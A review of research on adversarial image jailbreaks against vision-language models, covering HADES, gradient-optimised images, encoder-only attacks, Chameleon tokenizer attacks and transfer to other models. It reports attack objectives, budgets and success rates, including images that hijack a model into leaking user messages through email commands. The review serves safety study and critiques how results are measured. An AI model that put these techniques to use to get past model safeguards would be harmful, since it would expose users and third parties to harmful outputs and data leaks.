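Li and colleagues tested the open and closed models differently. Because the open models often misread the typographic word, they were prompted repeatedly until an answer contained the word or five retries had been used. This was meant to correct for misreading, but it can also inflate the success rate, because a short refusal often does not repeat the harmful word and would therefore lead to another attempt. For example, a model that answers harmfully 40% of the time would do so at least once in five independent attempts for 92% of requests. The effect in HADES must be smaller than this, because a refusal that names the word ends the attempts.

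Retries make the open models look less safe relative to Gemini and GPT-4V. They may also affect the comparison between stages. In the starting condition, the text also contained the harmful word, so a model could repeat it without reading the image and probably needed fewer attempts.

Wei and colleagues collected one answer per request and counted it as harmful if at least two of three automated methods agreed. They tested LLaVA-1.5 with the released gradient images, which Li and colleagues had made on that model, and measured a success rate of 76.1%, compared with the original 90.26%. The difference could come from the retries, the judge or the text that accompanied the images. Wei and colleagues do not specify whether that text was openly harmful.

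The InternVL-Chat results suggest that the text used with the gradient images may have been openly harmful. The success rate with those images was 31.4%, close to the 31.7% for openly harmful text without them and far below the 67.7% for harmless text. If so, the gradient images did not raise the success rate on InternVL-Chat, and the rate on LLaVA-1.5 was lower with them than the 84.9% without them. The benefit of the gradient stage would then be less certain than the original table suggests, at least when the harmful word stays in the text.

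The original experiment used Beaver-dam-7B, a model trained on human labels of harmful answers, as the judge. To check it, Li and colleagues had three people label LLaVA-1.5's answers to the full attack. Averaged over the five categories, the judge classified 90.3% of answers as harmful, compared with 88.9% for the people. The largest gap was on privacy, at 94.67% compared with 91.33%.

This supports the 90% figure, but it is a limited check of the judge. The paper compares total rates, which can match even if the judge and the people disagree about individual answers, because opposite errors cancel out. Most of the answers were also harmful, so a judge that labelled every answer harmful would have overstated the rate by only about 11 points. The check did not cover GPT-4V, where most answers were harmless and false alarms would matter more. For instance, an answer that only describes a violent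 picture may be harder to classify than a plain refusal.

Li and colleagues also tested two earlier attacks on LLaVA-1.5 with the same requests. One used an adversarial image. The other, a "compositional" attack, used images that look harmless but whose internal representations resemble those of harmful ones. Averaged over the five categories, the adversarial image scored 83.1%, the compositional attack 69.2% and HADES 90.3%. HADES also scored highest in every category.

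HADES beats the older adversarial-image attack by only about seven points on LLaVA-1.5. Without its gradient stage, HADES reached 78.53%, less than the older attack. An attacker with full access to LLaVA-1.5 could therefore achieve most of HADES's success rate without a hidden word or a harmful picture. The stages that need no gradients matter more when the attacker cannot inspect the model, as with Gemini. The researchers who designed HADES also ran the rival attacks, and did not report whether they allowed those attacks the same retries or tuned them as carefully, so a seven-point lead is weak evidence that HADES is the better method.

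### HADES as a benchmark

Li and colleagues present the instructions and images in their conference slides as a benchmark for other researchers. By 2025 it was a common test for new defences. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, tested a defence on five models using the benchmark's generated pictures, typographic images and adversarial perturbations, separately and in combination. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) lists both the benchmark and FigStep among its tests.

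However, a "HADES score" can refer to different versions of the attack. Wei and colleagues report that the released dataset lacks harmless versions of the text, so they had to take theirs from another attack's dataset. Anyone who uses the released text unchanged sends the harmful word openly, which skips the hiding stage. On InternVL-Chat, that choice alone lowered the success rate from 67.7% to 31.7%. Researchers may also use only some of the images or leave out the gradient images.

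Studies that use HADES also score attacks differently. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used HADES to compare models that write out their reasoning with ordinary ones. They drew three responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful, either in the reasoning or in the final answer. The attack success rate was 69.07% for R1-Onevision, a reasoning model, and 19.13% for Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from. The researchers' defence cut R1-Onevision's rate to 5.65%. Their scoring rule gives higher rates than a single attempt would. It may also widen the gap between the two models, because a model that writes out no reasoning has fewer places to produce harmful text.

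Recent models resist the attacks in the fixed HADES dataset well. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports results as the percentage of safe answers, which is 100 minus the attack success rate. Without any added defence, three sizes of Qwen3.5 and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model scored between 94.89% and 97.91%, so at most about 5% of the attacks succeeded. With so few successful attacks, it is hard to compare defences. The paper's own defence raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's score from 94.89% to 98.31%, but the Llama model's score barely changed, going from 95.87% to 95.68%.

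High scores on the released images do not show that these models would resist new HADES images. The released gradient images were computed for LLaVA-1.5, but an attacker with the weights of Qwen3.5 could compute a new one for that model. The dataset has also been public since 2024, and a model can learn to refuse its format, as Li and colleagues found when they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on half of it.

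## Experiments with full access to the model

Researchers use full access to a model to compute adversarial images for it and find out how badly it can fail. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now outdated, so their success rates do not reflect how current models perform. Newer studies still build on their methods, which differ mainly in what the attacker optimises. Some attacks target the model's output, while others target only the vision encoder's representation of the image.

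### Making unwanted outputs more likely

Qi and colleagues looked for an image that makes a small set of harmful sentences as probable as possible. Their objective is

x* = arg min over x ∈ B of −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x) + … + log p(yₘ | x)]

The sentences are y₁ to yₘ, and p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model produces sentence yᵢ given the image x. B is the set of images the attacker may use, such as every image within a budget of 16/255 of a given photograph. "Arg min" means the image for which the expression is lowest, and x* is that image.

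The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The sentence then adds about 23 to the total, since −log(0.1) ≈ 2.3. If a changed image raises each token's probability to 0.5, the sentence adds only about 7 and is almost ten million times as likely. Projected gradient descent can lower this total step by step.

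Qi and colleagues computed an image using 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. Their objective contained no harmful request. They paired the image with requests afterwards, so that one image might work for many requests.

Text is harder to search because a small step from one word's vector usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. A text attack can therefore use the gradient only to suggest replacements, and has to run the model to test them. Qi and colleagues allowed their text attack to use nonsensical text, but it still could not lower the objective as far as the image attack did with a budget of 16/255.

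Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether text attacks fail because models resist them or because the search is weak. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older text model, produce a chosen rare word, so each test problem had a known solution. Two existing text attacks solved 11.1% and 3.1% of these problems. A failed text attack from that period is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

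### Results on MiniGPT-4

Qi and colleagues tested their images on MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions in four categories. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and inspected them all by hand. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the harmful material.

| Input added to the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
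| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial image, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial image, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Adversarial image, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Adversarial image, no budget | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The adversarial images raised the rate of harmful answers in every category, but even with an ordinary picture of a panda, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to about half of the requests about disinformation or violence.

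Judging by the percentages, the four categories held 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions. That would make the overall rate about 40% with the ordinary image, 67% at 16/255 and 82% with no limit on the perturbation. The last category is too small to support firm conclusions, since its fall from 73.3% to 53.3% at the larger budget is a difference of six answers out of 30.

The adversarial text took more computation but raised the overall rate of harmful answers only to about 46%. It worked better than the 16/255 image on disinformation, but it halved the rate of harmful answers about violence, possibly because the unrelated tokens distracted the model.

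A larger automated test showed a smaller gap between image and text attacks. Qi and colleagues gave the model 1,225 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and scored the results with a toxicity classifier. The share of toxic outputs was 34.8% with the ordinary image, 53.6% with the 16/255 image, 54.8% with the adversarial text and 66.0% with the no-budget image. The adversarial text thus did about as well as the 16/255 image, which had to stay close to a photograph. Qi and colleagues caution that no theory guarantees the advantage of images, and that better search methods for text could narrow it.

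When the test was repeated on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, which had much stronger safety training, toxic outputs rose from 9.2% to 52.3%. Images made on one model had less effect on others, and an image-cleaning process removed much of the effect.

### Why one image affected other requests

None of the 66 hateful sentences was about disinformation or crime, yet the image made with no limit on pixel changes raised the rate of harmful answers on those topics by 42 and 34 percentage points. Qi and colleagues explain this by comparing their attack with prompt tuning, in which a developer uses a few examples of a task to adjust part of the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. This can work almost as well as retraining the model. The attack uses the same mathematics, with the image as the adjustable input and the hateful sentences as the examples. According to this account,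 the model learns more than the sentences themselves. It picks up a general way of answering from them, as it would pick up a style of translation from examples.

The toxicity test suggests that the effect spreads unevenly. Most of the 66 sentences attack people for their identity, and with the no-budget image, the share of outputs that did so rose from 2.7% to 17.4%. Sexually explicit outputs rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%. This fits the comparison with prompt tuning, in which examples should help most with similar tasks. But the researchers did not look inside the model, and the results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the image conveys hostility and the model continues in that tone.

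### Choosing the start of the answer, or all of it

Carlini and colleagues also targeted the model's output, but optimised only its beginning. They computed an image that made the model start its answer with a chosen toxic phrase, because they had found that a model which starts this way tends to continue. The attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The text attacks they tried succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, the safety-trained chatbot in their comparison.

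The 100% figure comes from an easy test, in which an answer counted as toxic if it contained the chosen word anywhere and the attacker could change the image without a fixed limit. The researchers also measured how far each successful image had moved from its random starting point, and LLaVA needed the smallest change. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average distances reported differ by a factor of only three to five.

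Full access is useful for measuring a model's worst-case behaviour, which interested Carlini and colleagues more than modelling a practical attacker. A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists and that someone with the weights can find it, which matters directly for open models. It does not prove that an outsider could find the same input, because they would have no gradients to follow.

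In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) used this kind of objective to control answers more precisely. They attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, and optimised each image over many user inputs so that it would also work on new ones. One attack made the model answer every input with a fixed text. Another made it copy the user's message into a command to send an email, which in a real assistant could leak private data. A third made it comply with harmful requests, and the researchers judged those answers by hand.

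The result depended sharply on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, the model never produced the fixed text or the email command, and it complied with 8% of the harmful requests, compared with 4% for the unaltered photograph. At 4/255, it produced the fixed text 94% of the time and the email command 80% of the time, and it complied with 76% of the harmful requests. At 8/255, it complied with 92% of them. The attacker does not have to control the whole picture, which matters for assistants that read screenshots of web pages. Altering a fixed square that covered 7% of the image produced the exact fixed text 95% of the time.

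More freedom sometimes gave worse results. With no limit on changes to the image, compliance with harmful requests fell to 64%. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the image had become too good at its literal objective, so the model produced the agreeable opening and then did not answer the question. The email attack also did worse with a budget of 8/255 (73%) than with 4/255 (80%), across 1,000 user inputs. The larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker, and the search must have missed better images. Success rates with full access are therefore lower bounds on how often a model can be made to fail.

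Planting a false belief was harder. Bailey and colleagues tried to make the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. The image worked for 5% of 20 test questions with a perturbation limit of 8/255, 40% at 32/255 and 85% with no limit. In the unlimited case, some answers did more than repeat the claim and named the Tiber as the river beside the tower.

Text attacks had also improved by then. Carlini and colleagues had conjectured that stronger text attacks would defeat safety training, and GCG, a method published in 2023, made the model in Bailey's experiment comply with 82% of harmful requests, ten percentage points fewer than the best image. Images had a much larger advantage in making the model produce a fixed text exactly, succeeding 99% of the time with pixel changes of up to 8/255, compared with 13.5% for GCG. Strict scoring explains part of this gap, because most of the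 GCG answers contained the right text followed by a few wrong tokens.

### Attacking only the vision encoder

In LLaVA, the language model receives nothing of the image except the vectors that the encoder and connector compute. Two pictures with the same encoder output are therefore the same picture as far as the language model is concerned. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, used this to attack a model without its language model's weights. They chose a harmful target image and altered a harmless-looking one until the encoder E gave nearly the same output for both, by minimising

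‖E(x) − E(x_target)‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two vectors. The attacker needs only the encoder, which is often a public model that many developers reuse. Each image took 10 to 15 minutes on one small cloud GPU.

The researchers paired these images with vague requests that contained no harmful words, and three volunteers labelled the answers. The most effective type of target was a harmful picture with harmful words in it. Attacks using this type succeeded 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, averaged over eight categories. Shayegani and colleagues warn that LLaMA-Adapter V2's lower rate does not mean it is safer, because it also understood images less well.

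The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models when the target was the encoder's representation of harmful text instead of an image. The encoder, CLIP, has a companion network for text, and the two place images and words in clearly separate regions even when the meaning is the same. Pushing an image's representation towards the text region probably makes it unlike anything the language model has learned to interpret.

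This attack uses gradients only to disguise the harmful image. If the encoder's outputs for the disguised image and the openly harmful target image match, the language model should react to both in the same way. The high success rates therefore depend on the weakness that HADES exploited, which is that models often failed to refuse when the harmful content was in the picture. A model that has learned to refuse such pictures should also refuse the disguised versions, but if only a separate filter was blocking the pictures, the disguised versions may get through.

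In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026), Zini, Addad and Kapusta applied the encoder-only method to four newer open models. They measured wrong descriptions, not refusals. The untargeted attack, which only had to make the model describe something other than what was there, worked at least 93% of the time on every model with a budget of about 13/255. At the same budget, the targeted attack, which had to make the model describe a second, randomly chosen picture, succeeded from 2.0% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% on Granite-Vision.

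The untargeted figures are harder to interpret, because a language model compared the descriptions before and after the attack, and the paper reports no comparison with random noise of the same strength. Such noise is very unlikely to explain the targeted results, because it would not make a model describe one particular unrelated picture.

The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these models, so computing gradients through it alone takes little compute. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack took about 100 seconds on one large GPU, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes. That failure may be due more to how the researchers ran the full attack than to the approach itself, since others had succeeded with it on other models.

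### Models that turn images into discrete tokens

All these attacks rely on an unbroken chain of differentiable operations from the pixels to the output. Chameleon, a family of open models from Meta, breaks that chain. It converts an image into 1,024 vectors and then replaces each vector h with the nearest entry in a fixed list, much as a text model looks up words in a vocabulary:

q = arg min over k of ‖h − eₖ‖

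Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries in the list, and q is the index of the chosen entry. A tiny change to h nearly always leaves q unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. q jumps at the boundary between two entries.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this by training a small network to approximate the lookup smoothly, so that gradients can pass through it. Without an attack, Chameleon gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of 80 harmful requests. The rate rose to about 71% with a separate image computed for each request, and to 72.5% with a single image computed on ten other requests. GCG, run separately for each request, reached 63.8%, and the researchers estimate that it needed about 2.7 times as much computation.

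These rates come from a model with a stand-in in place of the original lookup. The researchers built two stand-ins and also tested the images made with each after restoring the original lookup. Success fell from 71.3% to 47.5% for the first stand-in and from 70.0% to zero for the second. The 72.5% in the paper's abstract is for the second stand-in, whose images all failed with the original lookup, so it almost certainly describes the altered model and not Chameleon as released. The 47.5% is the better estimate of how often an attack using an image file would succeed against the original model.

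An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer can alter it, so they may not need an adversarial image to get harmful text. Rando and colleagues also tried an existing method that suppresses the internal signal for refusal, and Chameleon then gave unsafe answers to 81.3% of the requests. Adversarial images are more useful when someone else runs the same model, because the attacker can send it images but cannot alter it.

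In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found that rounding each vector to the nearest entry does not absorb small perturbations. They pushed the vectors as far as possible from their original values before the lookup, so that many were rounded to a different entry. This attack requires only the network that converts the image, which can be ten to a hundred times smaller than the language model. In most of their tests it did almost as much damage as an attack on the complete system. Classifiers built on UniTok, one of these converters, were right 84.1% of the time on clean images and 0% of the time under a full-system attack at 2/255. These tests measured recognition, not refusals. The researchers also report that altering an image so its tokens match those of a chosen picture can make a language model produce a chosen caption.

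The table compares what the attacks need. The times are for different hardware and goals, so they give only a rough idea of how much computation the attacks take.

| What the attacker optimises | Access needed | Computing reported |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output (Bailey and colleagues) | Weights of the whole model | Up to 12 hours on one data-centre GPU, for one image that works on many user inputs |
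| The encoder's representation (Shayegani and colleagues) | Weights of the vision encoder | 10 to 15 minutes on one small GPU |
| The encoder's representation (Zini and colleagues) | Weights of the vision encoder | About 100 seconds on one large GPU |
| The output of a model with discrete tokens (Rando and colleagues) | Weights of the whole model, and a trained stand-in for the lookup | Less than half of what a text attack needed |
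| The vectors before the lookup (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | Weights of the network that converts the image | No time given, but far less than for the whole model |

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models that were newer than MiniGPT-4 and had better safety training from refusing harmful requests. They computed one image for each of four open models and tested it on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests in 23 risk categories. They ran two versions of the attack, with different target outputs. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

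| Condition | Phi-3.5-Vision | Llama 3.2 Vision | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Text attack (GCG) | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.1 | 33.2 |
| Adversarial image, version 1 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 43.2 |
| Adversarial image, version 2 | 93.4 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 87.3 |

Three of the four models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 4% of the requests when these were sent on their own, but to between 65% and 93% when the stronger image was added. A low rate of unsafe answers to ordinary requests therefore gave little protection against an attacker with access to the weights. Phi-3.5-Vision appeared to be the most robust of the four when tested with the first version of the image, but was the least robust against the stronger one.

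The same model was the most resistant to the targeted attack by Zini and colleagues, which succeeded against it about 2% of the time. The two studies' results are compatible because their goals and budgets differed. Together they show that a model can resist an attack on its encoder and still be easy to attack through its output.

The exact rates depend on the judge, a version of Llama Guard that was given the answers but not the requests. The researchers compared it with SafeBench's judging procedure on a weaker attack. The two roughly agreed on Llama and Qwen, but for Phi-3.5-Vision, Llama Guard classified 16.1% of answers as unsafe and SafeBench's procedure 3.8%. This makes the 93.4% the least reliable figure in the table, although an error of that size would not explain the rise from 1.9%. The text attack seems to have used a general-purpose string rather than one computed for each model,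 which puts it at a disadvantage.

All four models came out in 2024 or earlier. Zini and colleagues included models from 2025 but did not test refusals. These studies therefore do not show how reliably current open models would still refuse when given an image computed for them.

Attacks that only aim to cause mistakes can look much weaker. With a budget of 16/255, Fox and colleagues lowered accuracy on questions about pictures from 87.4% to 76.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 42.8% to 36.2% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Meta reports 75.2% for the Llama model on the full test, so the model was probably not set up well in this experiment. The smaller budget of 8/255 had lowered its accuracy further, to 33.0%. This may be chance, as there were only 500 questions, or the search at 16/255 may again have missed more effective images.

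Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, object that many reported success rates do not distinguish disrupting an answer from controlling what it says. They tried to make four open models insert chosen content, such as a web address, into answers to harmless requests, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers with and without the attack. The attack changed the answer in 66.4% of pairs, but only 50 answers (0.76%) contained any trace of the chosen content, and two contained it word for word. The attack never changed the answers of one model, BLIP-2, so it changed those of the other three almost every time.

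The distinction is useful, but the tiny second figure does not show that full-access attacks cannot control a model. Liu and Lao first computed an image with the method of Rahmatullaev and colleagues. Because it looked obviously artificial, they used a separate network to turn it into a faint pattern that they could add to any photograph. They acknowledge that this step erases part of the content. Bailey and colleagues optimised their photograph directly on the model they attacked and, with the same budget of 16/255, got the exact text they wanted 99% of the time.

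## Tests on models the attacker cannot inspect

Early papers reported conflicting results on whether an image computed on an open model would transfer, meaning that it would also work on a model the attacker cannot inspect. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) listed four earlier papers that reported transfer and several that found little or none. Only two of the four tested jailbreaks, which make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The other two tested attacks meant to make models mislabel pictures or produce text chosen by the attacker.

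Schaeffer and colleagues dispute one of the two jailbreak results, the one by Niu and colleagues. Niu's team counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a stock refusal phrase, so nonsense would also count. They did not report how often the target models complied without the image. When Schaeffer's team sent LLaVA one of the example requests from Niu's paper without an image, LLaVA gave almost the same answer that Niu's team had presented as a success.

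Qi and colleagues had a more limited result. Their images made other models' output more toxic, which Schaeffer and colleagues class as partial transfer. An increase in toxicity is not enough to count as a jailbreak, because a model that completes a sentence with an insult can still refuse to help with a crime.

### A search across more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they built. Most came from Prismatic, a family that combines various vision encoders and language models using the same training code. This let the researchers change one part at a time and see whether it affected transfer. They looked for universal images, meant to work with many harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and how useful the answers were, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of answers given with the same image before optimisation.

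The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it was made for in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no clear difference, nor did the set of harmful requests used or whether the image started as noise or as a photograph.

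To test whether an image that works on several models exploits a weakness they share, the researchers made images for three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests it had not been optimised for, but it did not jailbreak any model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that one image can contain a separate attack on each of the eight models, without exploiting anything they have in common, because pixels allow vastly more different inputs than a short string of text. They did not test this idea, but it would explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one.

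None of the target models had received safety training on images, and some were built on language models with no safety training, so strong refusals do not explain why the attacks failed to transfer. The researchers stress that they tried only fairly simple attacks and do not claim that transferable ones are impossible.

### Transfer between near-identical models

The same team then tested transfer where it should be easiest, among four models that had started from identical weights. They attacked the model trained on the least data. The other three had been trained on the same data plus one or two further datasets. On those three, the rating for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

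Attacks also transferred less well as a model trained further. An image made for a model that had completed one pass through its training data still partly worked after another quarter or half pass. After three passes, the rating was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

A small difference in training was enough to prevent transfer. Some developers, including LLaVA's, train the connector alone first, while others train it together with the language model from the start. An image made for a model trained the second way had no effect on its counterpart trained the first way, although both had the same initial weights. The two language models began their own training with different connectors, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the way image vectors enter the language model largely determines whether an attack transfers.

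In a final experiment, they made each image using a group of these closely related models that excluded the intended target. Transfer improved as the group grew from one model to two and then eight. With eight, the ratings on most targets came close to the maximum. The exception was again the model whose connector had been trained first, where even the eight-model image failed.

### Why the same image affects two models differently

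Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation that starts from a simplified network,

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A network's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is the set of weights that turns this representation into an output. A second network can give the same output for every input even if its internal representation is rotated by a matrix Q. If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount. If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

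If the rotation is random and δ is the most damaging change of its size for the first network, the average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%. δ is as likely to push the second network's output in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model much as δ does. Words reach every language model as text, but an image arrives as vectors whose arrangement depends on the model's connector. The analogy is imperfect because the attacker changes pixels, an input that all the models share, and in the simplified network a change to a shared input would transfer perfectly. The main evidence for their explanation therefore comes from their experiments.

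The most useful of these tests used text attacks, with no image, on 16 Prismatic models. The researchers computed each attack on two of the models and tried it on the other 14. Success rates on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher for models built on the same kind of language model as the original two. Text attacks could therefore transfer between Prismatic models, although image attacks had not.

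Gupta and colleagues also compared how models represent the same ordinary pictures. Just after the connector, no two of the models they compared had similar vectors, although models with the same language model had similar representations by its last layer. When the researchers optimised the connector's output vectors instead of the pixels, the altered vectors transferred to other models. This suggests that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because of differences before the language model, rather than in it. Attacking someone else's system this way would be impractical, since the attacker would have to insert vectors inside it.

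The explanation fits the partial transfer between near-identical models. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on the input vectors of text-only models transferred well among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, whose representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction). They mostly failed between independently developed models, where the similarity was below 0.05. It is less clear how the explanation applies to Chameleon, which has no separate connector. Rando and colleagues also found no transfer of image jailbreaks between Chameleon models, and Gupta's team can only suppose that those models represent images differently too.

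### Newer attacks that do transfer

If images fail to transfer because they have too much freedom, restricting them should help. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cui, Li and colleagues tested a method that favours patterns that still work after being moved, resized or rotated. They computed an image on one open model and tried it on five others. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the average success rate rose from 5.96% without an attack to 52.19% with it.

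The attack also changes the wording of the request, so its success is not due entirely to the image. The researchers measured the effect of the wording alone on four of the five models. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Model | No attack | New wording, no image | New wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92 | 10.38 | 71.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.00 | 0.38 | 35.77 |
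| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.35 | 91.15 | 92.88 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.12 | 2.12 | 30.00 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounted for almost all of the attack's success. On the other three models it contributed little, and the image added between 28 and 62 percentage points to the success rate. An ordinary picture might also have added something, but the researchers made a more demanding comparison with an image made for the same purpose without the restrictions. That image averaged 29.86% across the four models, only a few points more than the wording alone. The restrictions therefore seem to matter, as conjectured earlier.

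Cui and colleagues ran older attacks in the same setting. The method of Qi and colleagues averaged a 5.61% success rate on the five other models, slightly less than with no attack. This is weak evidence about transfer because the image succeeded only 0.38% of the time on the model it was made for. UMK, which optimises an image and a string of text together, is a better test. It succeeded 70.00% of the time on the model it was made for and 5.19% on the others, the same pattern Schaeffer and colleagues had found.

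The new attack had a smaller effect on three small commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The average success rate rose from 20.00% to 32.26% on a set of requests that left out the most harmful ones. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 50 requests per model. The wording alone was not tested on these models, so it is unknown how much of the increase was due to the image.

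*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates on newer open models. Images made on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70.01% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.56% on Gemma 3 12B, compared with about 5% for the requests as plain text. This is an easier problem than the one Schaeffer's team set, because the attack makes its images for one request at a time and uses the target models' past responses. The researchers trained two small classifiers on each target's responses, one to predict whether it would answer and the other to predict whether the answer would be harmful.

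Yet learning from the targets seems to explain little of the success. FORCE, an earlier method designed to make images rely less on features specific to the source model, reached 66.14% and 74.62% in the same test. Both methods did better on Gemma than on the model the images were made for. That is unusual for a transferred attack, but Gemma was the easiest of the three models to attack directly.

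Some test categories, such as financial and health advice, cover questions that a model might reasonably answer, so Cui and colleagues left three such topics out of one of their tests. Excluding the same three from Zhang and colleagues' results changes neither average by more than two points. The transfer test did not include an ordinary picture as a control, but an older attack that shows the models harmful pictures and text reached only 28% on InternVL and 30% on Gemma. Zhang's team also report that two commercial models gave harmful answers to their images more often than to typographic images.

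These results are good evidence that image jailbreaks can transfer, at least between open models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. Transfer still depends on how similar the models are. *Mosaic* (Lan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that image attacks worked better when the source and target came from the same model family. Cui's team found that larger target models were generally harder to attack.

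### Four outcomes that papers call success

Papers on attacks against commercial models often report success rates above 90%, although jailbreaks are difficult to transfer. Differences in what the researchers counted as success explain much of this apparent conflict.

| Outcome | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Disruption | The answer differs from the answer to the unaltered image |
| Misdescription | The model describes something that is not in the image, often a picture the attacker chose |
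| Injection | The answer contains words or claims the attacker chose |
| Jailbreak | The model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse |

In the study by Liu and Lao, images disturbed 66.4% of answers but inserted chosen content into fewer than 1%, so the first outcome, disruption, can be far more common than the third, injection. The 66.4% figure comes from a program that compares the text of two answers, so it includes fairly small changes. When a language model judged the same pairs, it found a substantial or complete change in 46.6%, which is still far above the injection rate.

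Liu and Lao graded injection on a scale from no trace of the chosen content, through a related theme or a close variant, to the exact phrase. The few successes occurred mostly with screenshots and documents. Such images often contain web addresses or account details, so an inserted one is less out of place there than in a photograph of a dog. To check the judge, they compared its injection grades for 110 pairs with a second set of labels and found substantial agreement. The second set came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, although the paper calls this a comparison with a human labeller. The two models may share some errors.

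All the questions in that study were harmless, so it contains no evidence about jailbreaks. A jailbreak rate can't be inferred from the disruption rate either, because an image that disrupts the model by turning a clear answer into confused text would do the same to instructions for a crime.

### Misdescription on commercial models

Attacks transfer to commercial models most often when they aim to make the model misdescribe a picture. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only open models to alter 100 pictures within a budget of 16/255. Each altered picture was meant to make a commercial model describe a different picture chosen by the researchers. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the attack and tested it on newer models.

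Both papers mainly count an attack as successful if a language model rates the attacked model's descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen picture as similar enough. For a second, stricter measure, people wrote several keywords for each chosen picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and the researchers checked how many of them the description of the altered picture matched. The table gives both results in percent.

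| Model | Study | Similar description | All keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 95 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Li and colleagues | 78 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Li and colleagues | 29 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues | 61 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 97 | 48 |

The models usually identified the general subject of the chosen picture but missed some of its details. Even so, in most attempts on five of the six models, an attacker with no access to them got the model to describe something that was not there.

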